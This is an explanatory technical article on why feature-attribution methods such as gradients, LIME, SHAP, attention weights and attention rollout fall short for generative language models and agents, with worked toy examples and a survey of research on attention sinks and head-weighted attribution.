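# Why saliency maps, LIME and attention tracing fall short for generative models and AI agents

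## How the three methods explain one prediction, and what changes when a model writes or acts

Feature attribution techniques give each part of a machine-learning model's input a score, called an attribution, meant to show how much that part contributed to the output. The parts are pixels or patches in a photograph, and tokens (words and word fragments) in a text. Saliency maps derive the scores from the model's gradients. LIME repeatedly deletes parts of the input and fits a simple model to the results. Attention tracing takes the scores from attention weights inside the transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models.

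Researchers built saliency maps and LIME for classifiers, which take one input and return one label. Many systems that people now want explained work differently. A chatbot's answer may run to hundreds of words, and each word depends on those before it. An agent searches the web, runs code and edits files, and the result of one step shapes the next. Toolmakers have still adapted the methods to generated text, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) cites three such adaptations, two from this year. The meaning of the scores for generated text depends on what they meant for a classifier.

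### A four-word review

Suppose a film site runs a sentiment classifier on its readers' reviews, and one reader writes "funny and not boring". The classifier returns a score of 3, where a positive score means a favourable review.

The simplest way to assign credit for the score of 3 to individual words is leave-one-out, which deletes one word, runs the classifier again, and takes the drop in score as that word's attribution. In symbols, $\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$, where $f$ is the classifier's score, $x$ the full review, $x_{\setminus i}$ the review without word $i$, and $\phi_i$ the attribution of that word. Suppose the classifier gives 1 to "and not boring", 3 to "funny not boring", 0 to "funny and boring" and 1 to "funny and not". The attributions are then 2 for "funny", 0 for "and", 3 for "not" and 2 for "boring".

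Two things look odd. The scores add up to 7, although the classifier returned only 3, and "boring" counts in the film's favour. Both oddities come from the pair "not boring". Deleting either word breaks the pair, so each word collects the credit for the whole of it. This classifier is a toy, and its complete rule fits on one line:

$$f = 2z_{\text{funny}} - z_{\text{not}} - 2z_{\text{boring}} + 4\,z_{\text{not}}\,z_{\text{boring}}$$

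Each $z$ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. The last term is the interaction between "not" and "boring". People want attributions because nobody can write down such a rule for a real network. Here we know the rule, so we can compare each method's output with it.

### Gradients

The gradient saliency score of an input element is

$$s_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

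where $x_i$ is the $i$-th element of the input and the derivative measures how fast the score $f$ changes when that element changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied it to image classifiers. In a linear model the size of a weight is a fair measure of importance. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one particular image a linear function approximates it, and the derivatives are the weights of that function. One backward pass through the network yields all of them. For text, $x_i$ is one entry in a token's embedding, the long list of numbers that stands for the token inside the model, so practitioners have to collapse many derivatives into one score per token.

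A gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input, and that can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example: a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the saliency score is zero too, even though $x$ is the only thing that could have produced the output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line that leads from a neutral starting point to the actual input:

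$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The starting point $x'$ is the baseline, for instance a black image or an all-zero embedding. The number $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 gradient calls approximates the integral. The scores satisfy completeness, which means they add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline.

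Both formulas apply to the review if each $z$ can take any value between 0 and 1. The plain gradient then reproduces the leave-one-out scores of 2, 0, 3 and 2. Integrated Gradients, with the empty review as its baseline, gives 2, 0, 1 and 0. Near the start of the path, where the value for "not" is close to 0, increasing the value for "boring" lowers the score. Near the end, it raises the score by as much, so the two effects cancel over the whole path. The four numbers now add up to 3.

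They also depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026) show this in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* with the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each variable gets 1/2. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. Neither answer is wrong, because each compares the point with a different baseline.

### LIME and SHAP

LIME treats the classifier as a sealed box. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, generate many damaged copies of the input, record the classifier's score for each, and fit a linear model that predicts the score from which parts are present. The coefficients of this surrogate model are the explanation. The fit minimises

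$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $z$ is a damaged copy, and $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros that records which words it still contains. The surrogate is $g(z') = w_0 + \sum_i w_i z'_i$, with a constant $w_0$ and one coefficient $w_i$ per word. The kernel $\pi_x(z)$ gives copies closer to the original more weight in the fit. $D$ is a distance (cosine distance for text), and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity; for text, it caps the number of words with nonzero coefficients.

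For the four-word review a fit by hand is possible. With $\sigma = 0.25$ the full review has weight 1, copies with one word missing about 0.75, and copies with two missing about 0.25. Shorter copies weigh less than 0.02 and can be ignored. That leaves eleven versions:

| Version | Classifier's score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| funny and not boring | 3 | 1 |
| and not boring | 1 | 0.75 |
| funny not boring | 3 | 0.75 |
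| funny and boring | 0 | 0.75 |
| funny and not | 1 | 0.75 |
| not boring | 1 | 0.25 |
| and boring | −2 | 0.25 |
| and not | −1 | 0.25 |
| funny boring | 0 | 0.25 |
| funny not | 1 | 0.25 |
| funny and | 2 | 0.25 |

Weighted least squares gives coefficients of 2.03 for "funny", 0.03 for "and", 2.23 for "not" and 1.23 for "boring", with a constant of −2.74. If all sixteen possible versions count equally, the coefficients become 2, 0, 1 and 0. The classifier is the same in both fits, but the change in kernel width turns "boring" from a clear contributor into an irrelevant word.

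SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, takes its rule from game theory. Add the words one at a time in every possible order, note how much each word changes the score when it arrives, and average:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ words, $S$ is a subset of $N$ without word $i$, $|S|$ is its size, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the words in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of orderings of the $n$ words in which exactly the words in $S$ come before $i$. Lundberg and Lee also proved that LIME's regression returns the same values under one particular kernel.

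| Word | Leave-one-out; gradient | LIME, $\sigma = 0.25$ | LIME, equal weights; Integrated Gradients; SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| funny | 2 | 2.03 | 2 |
| and | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| not | 3 | 2.23 | 1 |
| boring | 2 | 1.23 | 0 |
| Sum | 7 | 5.52 | 3 |

The methods agree on "funny" and "and", whose effects don't depend on other words, but disagree on the two words whose effects depend on each other. Disagreement on this scale is also normal with real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings).

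### Attention weights

A transformer represents each token as a vector and repeatedly updates that vector with information from other tokens. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, set the proportions of the mixture with this formula:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\!\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{l} \exp\!\left(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

The model derives a query vector $q_i$ from the token it is updating and a key vector $k_j$ from each token it may draw on. Their dot product measures how well the two match, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in each vector. The sum in the denominator covers every available token $l$, so the weights for token $i$ add up to 1. The model then takes a third vector, the value, from each token and averages the values using these weights.

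Because attention weights are positive and sum to 1, they look like ready-made attribution scores. Vaswani and colleagues suggested as a side benefit that attention "could yield more interpretable models", and they printed examples in which single heads seemed to follow the grammar of a sentence. A head is one of several copies of the attention computation that run in parallel in every layer. The original design had eight heads in each of its six encoder layers and six decoder layers, so even a short sentence produces dozens of weight tables, which have to be combined to get one score per word. Averaging the heads of the last layer is common, while attention rollout multiplies the tables through all layers.

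Unlike the other two methods, attention has a formula that does not include the classifier's score $f$, so the weights are the same whether someone wants to explain a favourable verdict or an unfavourable one.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Deleting "boring" lowers this classifier's score by 2, so leave-one-out correctly marks the word as a point in the film's favour. A reader who sees that will probably still distrust the explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. Sun adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps someone do a job.

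In the LIME paper, one explanation was valuable because it was implausible. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation for one post highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset, which a more sensible-looking explanation would have hidden.

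The reverse case is more dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the explanations that look better, even though the highlights contain nothing about the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. Researchers usually test faithfulness by erasing the parts that the explanation ranks highest and checking that the output changes, or by erasing the lowest-ranked parts and checking that the output stays stable. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. Any summary of a complicated model loses something, so it is always possible to find a counter-example, but a single one shows little about whether the method is good enough for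 a given model and task.

### What changes when a model writes

A language model is also a classifier of a kind. Given some text, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities. To write, it picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

$$P(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x) \times p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times p(y_T \mid x, y_{<T})$$

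Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, and $T$ is the answer's length in tokens. The token at step $t$ is $y_t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything the model has written before that step. A 500-token answer consists of 500 predictions, each with a different input, and most inputs contain the model's own earlier output.

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) illustrates the consequence with a translation. A model asked for "The dog is black" in French writes "Le chien est noir". An attribution for "noir" that covers all the text so far puts most of its weight on "Le chien est", because those words make an adjective likely. If the attribution covers only the prompt, the weight moves to "black". Both maps are correct, but reading the first as if it were the second leads to errors. Suppose a summary contains an invented fact, and the map for that word puts most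 of the weight on the preceding words of the summary. Someone who takes this as evidence that the source document played no part commits what Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy, because the map did not isolate the document's contribution.

He also measured how Integrated Gradients distributes attribution, using 120 trivia questions that a small open model answered in at most 16 tokens. The model's own earlier words received 29% of the total, the question 25%, and the system prompt 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens, which carry no content. When he held the earlier words fixed and attributed only to the prompt, about half of the five top-ranked prompt tokens changed. These are short factual answers from one model, so the exact shares will not carry over to essays or code.

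### Choosing the number to explain

Taking a derivative and fitting LIME's regression both require a single output number. The sentiment classifier produced one, but a generative model produces text, so the analyst has to choose a target, which is the number that the attribution will explain.

The narrowest choice is the score of one token. Even this leaves a decision open, because the score can be the logit, the probability or the logarithm of the probability. Nguyen compared all three for the same tokens and found that they ranked the words of the prompt differently, with rank correlations between 0.47 and 0.62. The gradients show why. Write $\ell_v$ for the logit of token $v$ and $p_v$ for its probability. Then

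$$\nabla \log p_v = \nabla \ell_v - \sum_u p_u \nabla \ell_u, \qquad \nabla p_v = p_v \, \nabla \log p_v$$

where $u$ runs over the whole vocabulary. The logit concerns one token alone, while the log-probability also reflects what happens to its rivals. Between log-probability and probability the only difference is the factor $p_v$. At a single point that factor scales every word's gradient alike, so a plain saliency map would rank the words identically. Integrated Gradients adds up many points with different values of $p_v$, and the order can change. The choice is older than language models: Simonyan and colleagues preferred raw class scores when they generated images typical of a class, since a probability can also rise because the other classes have become less likely. A further option is the difference between the scores of two competing tokens.

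To explain a whole answer, the analyst can add up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The procedure keeps the original answer, feeds it to the model after an altered version of the prompt, and measures how much less likely that exact wording becomes. The model does not generate a new answer. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses this drop in likelihood, for one target sentence at a time, in its versions of both LIME and leave-one-out. Calculating the drop requires token probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide.

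When the model returns only text, the remaining option is to measure similarity. The analyst runs the model on the damaged prompt and scores how close the new answer is to the old one, by shared words or by the distance between embeddings. This score can disagree sharply with the log-probability. If removing a sentence leads the model to paraphrase its first answer, the original wording has become much less likely, but the similarity has hardly changed. The attribution will also miss any change that the similarity measure ignores. A word-overlap measure, for example, will rate "the film is worth seeing" and "the film is not worth seeing" as nearly identical.

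Integrated Gradients should satisfy completeness by construction, meaning that its attributions add up to the change in the model's score between baseline and input. In practice, how closely they do also depends on what the analyst holds fixed. The model in Nguyen's experiments is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. As the method moves from baseline to input, the selection of sub-networks changes abruptly, and the gradient doesn't capture the resulting jumps in the score. With 200 steps on the path, the median gap between the sum of the attributions and the actual change in score was 47% of that change. Freezing the selection reduced the gap to 17%. The rankings were still informative, since deleting tokens in order of attribution beat random deletion on 91% of the targets. Failing completeness is therefore not a good reason to discard a ranking,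 at least for single tokens in short answers.

### What changes when a model acts

An agent wraps a language model in a loop. The model receives a goal and a list of tools, reasons about what to do, and issues a call to one of them. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context, and the model decides on its next move. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, call the record of such a run its trajectory, $\tau$. It is a chain that leads from one state to the next:

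$$\tau:\quad s_0 \to a_0 \to o_0 \to s_1 \to \cdots \to s_T$$

At step $t$, the agent has an internal state $s_t$, which includes anything in its memory, takes an action $a_t$, and receives an observation $o_t$. A classifier, written $y = f(x)$, instead maps one input to one output, with no further steps.

Suppose an agent has to find a film under two hours and put an evening showing in someone's calendar. It searches the listings ($a_0$), receives a page of films ($o_0$), and chooses one, but notes the 95-minute running time of the film on the next line. It then picks a cinema and books a slot for a film that lasts two and a half hours. Each later step is reasonable given the note. An attribution for the final booking call might well point to the note, and this would be correct because the model was using the note at that moment. But the user wants to know how the wrong running time got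 into the note, which that attribution doesn't explain.

The target is also harder to define. For a single step, it can be the log-probability of the tool call, if the model exposes its probabilities. Success or failure is a property of the whole trajectory rather than of any single output. To learn how a sentence in the instructions affected success, someone has to remove the sentence and run the agent again, and the new run may visit other pages and call other tools. For a single step, Chaduvula and colleagues ask why the agent took this action now, given its state and the alternatives open to it, but an attribution over the words in the context does not list those alternatives.

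### What the methods take for granted

The sentiment classifier has the whole review before it starts computing. Leave-one-out, LIME and the gradient methods all start from a fixed input like this and compare it with altered versions. When a model generates text, its input grows with every token, and when it acts as an agent, part of the input comes from websites and programs outside the model.

The methods also assume that each input has a single output, as with the toy classifier, which returns 3 every time. Language models often sample their tokens at random, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different outputs for the same input on different runs, so an attribution computed from one sampled answer explains only that answer.

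Some of these methods also have to simulate removing part of the input. LIME deletes words, Integrated Gradients starts from a zero embedding or a black image, and SHAP averages over values that the missing part might have had. Each method assumes that the model will respond as if the part were absent, even when the resulting input is off-distribution (unlike anything in its training data). *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) notes that leave-one-out also assumes the parts are independent. Raw attention weights can be read without removing anything, but testing whether they are faithful usually requires removal.

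Finally, a list of scores implies that effects roughly add up. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption and note that they do not necessarily endorse it. Lundberg and Lee define a class of methods, including LIME and SHAP, that explain a prediction as a constant plus one term per part of the input. When they introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a model may be too non-linear for any linear explanation, even close to the input, and suggested reporting how well the surrogate fits. For the four-word review, such a report would show that the surrogate gives 2.78 for the full text, close to the classifier's 3, but −0.68 for "funny and", where the classifier gives 2.

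## Attention weights as explanations, from the 2019 dispute to long-context models

A model that uses attention computes the weights anyway, so displaying them takes almost no extra computation. By 2019, researchers often plotted them as heatmaps over the input and treated the darkest words as the reasons for the prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this interpretation and rejected it. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Both studies used recurrent networks with a single attention layer, not transformers, so their results don't transfer directly to current language models.

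### Jain and Wallace's experiments

Most of the models were BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions and produce a vector $h_t$ at each word. The attention layer gives each vector a weight $\alpha_t$, and the output layer receives only the weighted average $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$. Jain and Wallace trained such models on seven classification tasks, including film reviews, news topics and hospital discharge summaries. They also used question answering and a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

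"Attention is not Explanation" argued that faithful attention should agree with other measures of importance. The paper ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient and by leave-one-out, and compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones. Depending on the task, attention's average correlation was 0.08 to 0.47 with gradients and 0.05 to 0.44 with leave-one-out. Gradients and leave-one-out correlated more strongly with each other, by more than 0.2 on average.

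When they replaced the BiLSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. Their explanation was that a BiLSTM's vector at one word may contain information from all the others, so the weight a heatmap shows for that word may reflect a mixture of words. They also acknowledged that Kendall's $\tau$ counts every pair of words, including hundreds of unimportant ones, and that attention may agree better with the other methods on the few top-ranked words.

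They also expected that very different weights should lead to a different prediction. To test this they kept the trained network fixed and changed only the weights. In one negative film review the model put much of its attention on "waste", yet randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They then searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged. For a single alternative $\tilde\alpha$ to the original weights $\hat\alpha$, the search is

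$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \hat\alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y(\tilde\alpha), \hat y(\hat\alpha)\big) \le \epsilon$$

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets that don't overlap. TVD is half the sum of the absolute changes in the predicted probabilities, and $\epsilon$ was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. For many texts the search came close to the maximum JSD. In the film review it moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was", and the output stayed at 0.01. The clearest exception was the discharge summaries of patients with diabetes, where changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words decide those cases.

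### Wiegreffe and Pinter's four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing but objected to the altered weights. In a real model, the parameters that produce the weights are trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace instead optimised new weights for each text separately, without showing that any trained model would produce them. An average review in the IMDb film dataset has 179 words, so with 179 numbers to adjust and one output to preserve, it is unsurprising that other solutions exist. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

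They first checked whether the models needed attention at all. Fixing all attention weights at the same value lowered F1 (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) by less than 0.01 on two news tasks. Changing the weights of a model that barely needs attention cannot show whether attention explains anything, so they dropped both tasks.

Next they trained eight models that differed only in their random starting points, to see how much attention weights vary by chance. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of short film-review sentences, the weights were similar across models. For patients without diabetes they varied widely, so the extreme alternatives that Jain and Wallace found for this group are less impressive.

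Another test transferred the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. If the weights mark important words, they should improve this network's performance. The network did better with them than with equal weights or weights it had learned itself, though the gain on SST was tiny.

Finally, they trained a complete rival model to make the same predictions with different attention. For each text, its training loss was

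$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the rival and $b$ the original model. KL is another measure of the difference between two distributions, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards different attention. Unlike the earlier search, this one had to find a single set of parameters that worked for every text. It succeeded to a degree. On the IMDb reviews the attention moved by an average JSD of 0.405, while the predictions moved by only 0.014. When Wiegreffe and Pinter gave a rival's weights to the simple network, however, its performance dropped on three of the four tasks.

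| F1 score | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM with equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, its own weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, rival's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

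These results partly support both sides. Trained attention clearly contains information about which words matter for the task. But this doesn't show that the weights are faithful explanations, since a word that is generally informative about diabetes can get a high weight even if the network didn't rely on it for this patient. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. They added that their rival models should worry anyone who hopes to find the one true explanation in attention.

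### Why not use saliency?

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, questioned why researchers would use attention as an explanation at all. The goal in most papers in the debate was to show a model developer which words were most relevant to a prediction. Saliency methods were designed for that, and they typically cover the whole computation from input word to output, whereas an attention weight describes one step in the middle. Attention also has little practical advantage, because computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. Researchers who judge attention by how well it matches gradients could use the gradients instead.

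Bastings and Filippova acknowledged that saliency methods have limits, since deleting words can produce off-distribution inputs and a list of word scores is an explanation only in a narrow sense. They also thought studying what attention does inside a model was worthwhile in itself.

The debate also inherited a problem from earlier work by relying on text classification, a task where attention matters little. Randomizing the attention weights barely affects a classifier, but making them equal seriously damages a translation system. This limits what the 2019 experiments can show about transformers, in which attention is the only mechanism that moves information from one token to another.

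### From one attention layer to thousands of heads

Most current chatbots are decoders, transformers in which each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) lists the sizes of Meta's open Llama 3.1 models. The smallest has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads, and the largest has 126 layers and 16,128 heads. After a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the smallest model computes about a million attention weights to produce one new token, and the largest computes about 16 million.

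The crudest way to reduce attention weights to one score per input token is to average them over all heads, all layers and all tokens of the answer. *AttnTrace* (2025), a method for finding the malicious or false passages in a prompt that led to an answer, uses this average as a baseline. The average counts a head that copies facts from the prompt and a head that tracks punctuation equally.

The mixing that Jain and Wallace suspected in BiLSTMs also happens in transformers, and repeats at every layer. In the review "funny and not boring", the vector at "boring" may already contain the negation after a few layers. If a later head puts a high weight on that position, it may be using "not", but the heatmap will highlight "boring".

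In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) measured how well attention weights reflect each word's influence on a prediction at different layers. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, then compared its attention with the effect of blanking out each word. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, 0.10 in the second, slightly negative in the third and fourth, and only 0.29 in the last, the layer people often display.

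### Attention sinks

In many heads of a large decoder, most of the attention weight goes to the first token, whatever the text is about. This token, called an attention sink, is often just a marker for the beginning of the sequence.

Barbero and colleagues counted the heads that give the first token an average weight of at least 0.8. In Llama 3.1, these made up 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model. They also write that almost 80% of the largest model's attention goes to this token in a typical prompt, though the head count alone implies only that the average is at least 62% (78% of heads times 0.8). In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the share directly in a model they had trained, and found that the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average and 83% in one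 layer.

Heads do this because their weights must sum to 1. A head with nothing to add to a token must still put its weight somewhere, and the least disruptive place is a token whose value vector is close to zero. In Google's Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues examined a head that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the beginning marker, which had the smallest value vector of all the tokens they plotted.

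A small example shows what this does to a heatmap. Suppose a head gives weight 0.8 to the first token and 0.2 to a later word, and suppose their values are 0.1 and 2.0. (Real values are vectors, but single numbers are enough here.)

| Token | Weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Later word | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 |

The first token looks four times as important as the word when measured by weight, but the word contributes five times as much. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) goes further and treats the sink's value as zero. The sink then controls the strength of the head's output, because the more weight it takes, the less the other tokens can contribute.

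Leaving the first token out of the heatmap helps, but sinks also form at delimiters and words such as "and" or "of", and a head can be inactive without a sink. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve ways of finding inactive heads in 14 models. On average, more than 12% of the heads could be switched off while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, within 1% of the original. The most reliable sign of an inactive head was a small output. Looking only at the weight on the first token would have missed more than 7% of the inactive heads, some of which may have ordinary-looking attention.

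The first token does affect the model's predictions. In small models that Barbero and colleagues had trained with a marker always in the first position, removing the marker raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Leave-one-out would therefore rate this token as extremely important. That rating would correctly describe the model's mechanics, but it would be useless to someone who wants to know which part of a document led to an answer.

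The strength of the sinks also depends on the model's design. Qiu and colleagues added a gate that multiplies each head's output by learned values between 0 and 1, so a head can reduce its output without a sink. The first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports less success with an artificial sink that the model could use instead of the first token. The first token remained a sink in several heads, and the developers left the artificial sink out of their final design.

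Researchers can also test attention weights by raising them deliberately and checking whether the output changes, as Jain and Wallace did with classifiers. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised the attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head of four small decoders of up to 3.2 billion parameters. The increase was 16–24% in the cases they checked. GPT-2 and the smaller of two Llama models showed no effect, the larger Llama model seemed to get slightly worse, and the effects on the fourth model roughly cancelled out. They conclude that these tokens matter through the information stored at their positions and not through the attention they receive. The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion, because they confirmed the increase only for tokens five positions away, while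 the missing effects were at distances of 40 to 90, and each Llama result rests on two random seeds.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout to deal with the mixing of positions. It traces the weights back through all layers to the original input tokens. For each layer $\ell$, rollout averages the attention tables of all heads into one table $\bar A^{(\ell)}$, combines it with the identity matrix $I$, and multiplies the results:

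$$\hat A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac12 \bar A^{(\ell)} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \hat A^{(L)} \hat A^{(L-1)} \cdots \hat A^{(1)}$$

The identity matrix represents the residual connection, which carries each token's vector to the next layer alongside the output of attention. The entry $R_{ij}$ sums the weights of all paths from input token $j$ to position $i$ in the last layer, where a path's weight is the product of the weights along it.

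Rollout worked well in the verb experiment, raising the correlation with blanking out words from 0.29 to 0.71 in the last layer. The gain was negligible on a pretrained model that classified film reviews, where rollout's correlation with gradients was 0.13, compared with 0.09 for raw attention.

The rollout formula omits value vectors, so a sink with weight 0.8 counts for 0.8 however little its value vector contributes. It also ignores the feed-forward layers that transform each vector between attention steps, treats all heads as equal, and assumes that the residual connection always accounts for exactly half. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which uses the method throughout, therefore defines "influence" as what rollout propagates, not as the actual evolution of the model's internal vectors. Like raw attention, rollout has no target, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation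 Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes for image classifiers. For a language model, this means rollout gives the same map for the token the model chose and for every alternative it rejected.

Decoders add a bias of their own, which Abnar and Zuidema themselves warned about. Consider a decoder with three tokens in which every head spreads its attention evenly over the tokens available to it. No token is special, but the first is available to all three positions and the third only to itself. For the last position, rollout gives these shares:

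| Layers | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| 6 | 73% | 18% | 9% |
| 32 | 99.98% | 0.02% | under 0.001% |

With 32 layers, as in the smallest Llama 3.1 model, attention rollout puts practically all the weight on the first token, even without an attention sink. Abnar and Zuidema recommended correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to before applying rollout to a decoder.

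*AtMan* (2023) tests rollout on a generative decoder. It limits rollout to the positions of the target text and compares the highlighted parts of the input with human annotations. On the question-answering dataset SQuAD, rollout reached a mean average precision of 23.1, while AtMan's own method, which suppresses the attention to a token and measures the effect on the output, reached 73.7. The gap is large, although agreement with annotations is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, and the comparison comes from AtMan's developers.

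### Learning how much each head should count

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) make the best argument for attention as an explanation. They accept that averaging all heads is unreliable. Their method, AT2, instead uses ablations to learn how much weight to give each head.

One example uses a question about the shortest field goal in an American football report. The model answers 21 yards and adds that the kicker scored from 27, 21 and 25 yards. While it writes this sentence, head 4 in layer 19 attends to exactly these three numbers in the report. Two other heads attend to unrelated words, so averaging over all heads would hide the useful pattern.

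AT2 gives part $s_i$ of the input the score

$$\tau_i = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s_i)$$

where $a_{\ell h}(s_i)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays to $s_i$, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ is how much this head counts. If all coefficients are equal, the formula is the plain average again.

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and made 32 versions of each, hiding each input token with probability one half. They measured how likely the model's original sentence was in each version. They then adjusted the coefficients so that the summed scores of the visible tokens correlated as closely as possible with these measurements. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but it only has to be done once. AT2 then reuses the same coefficients for every answer, whereas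 LIME and its relatives fit a new surrogate each time.

The tests used Llama 3.1 8B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini on news summaries and three question-answering datasets, and also covered the written reasoning of a DeepSeek model. Each dataset contributed 400 examples. One measure was how much the answer's log-probability fell when the five highest-scoring parts were removed. The other was the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random ablations. AT2 consistently beat average attention and gradients. It did about as well as a surrogate fitted to each answer with many ablations, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

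AT2 is also fast. On Llama 3.1 8B, it took less than half the time of one ordinary run of the model and an eighth of the time of a backward pass, while a surrogate of similar quality needed at least 32 runs. This weakens Bastings and Filippova's point that attention has no real advantage in compute, at least for someone who needs to explain thousands of answers from the same model.

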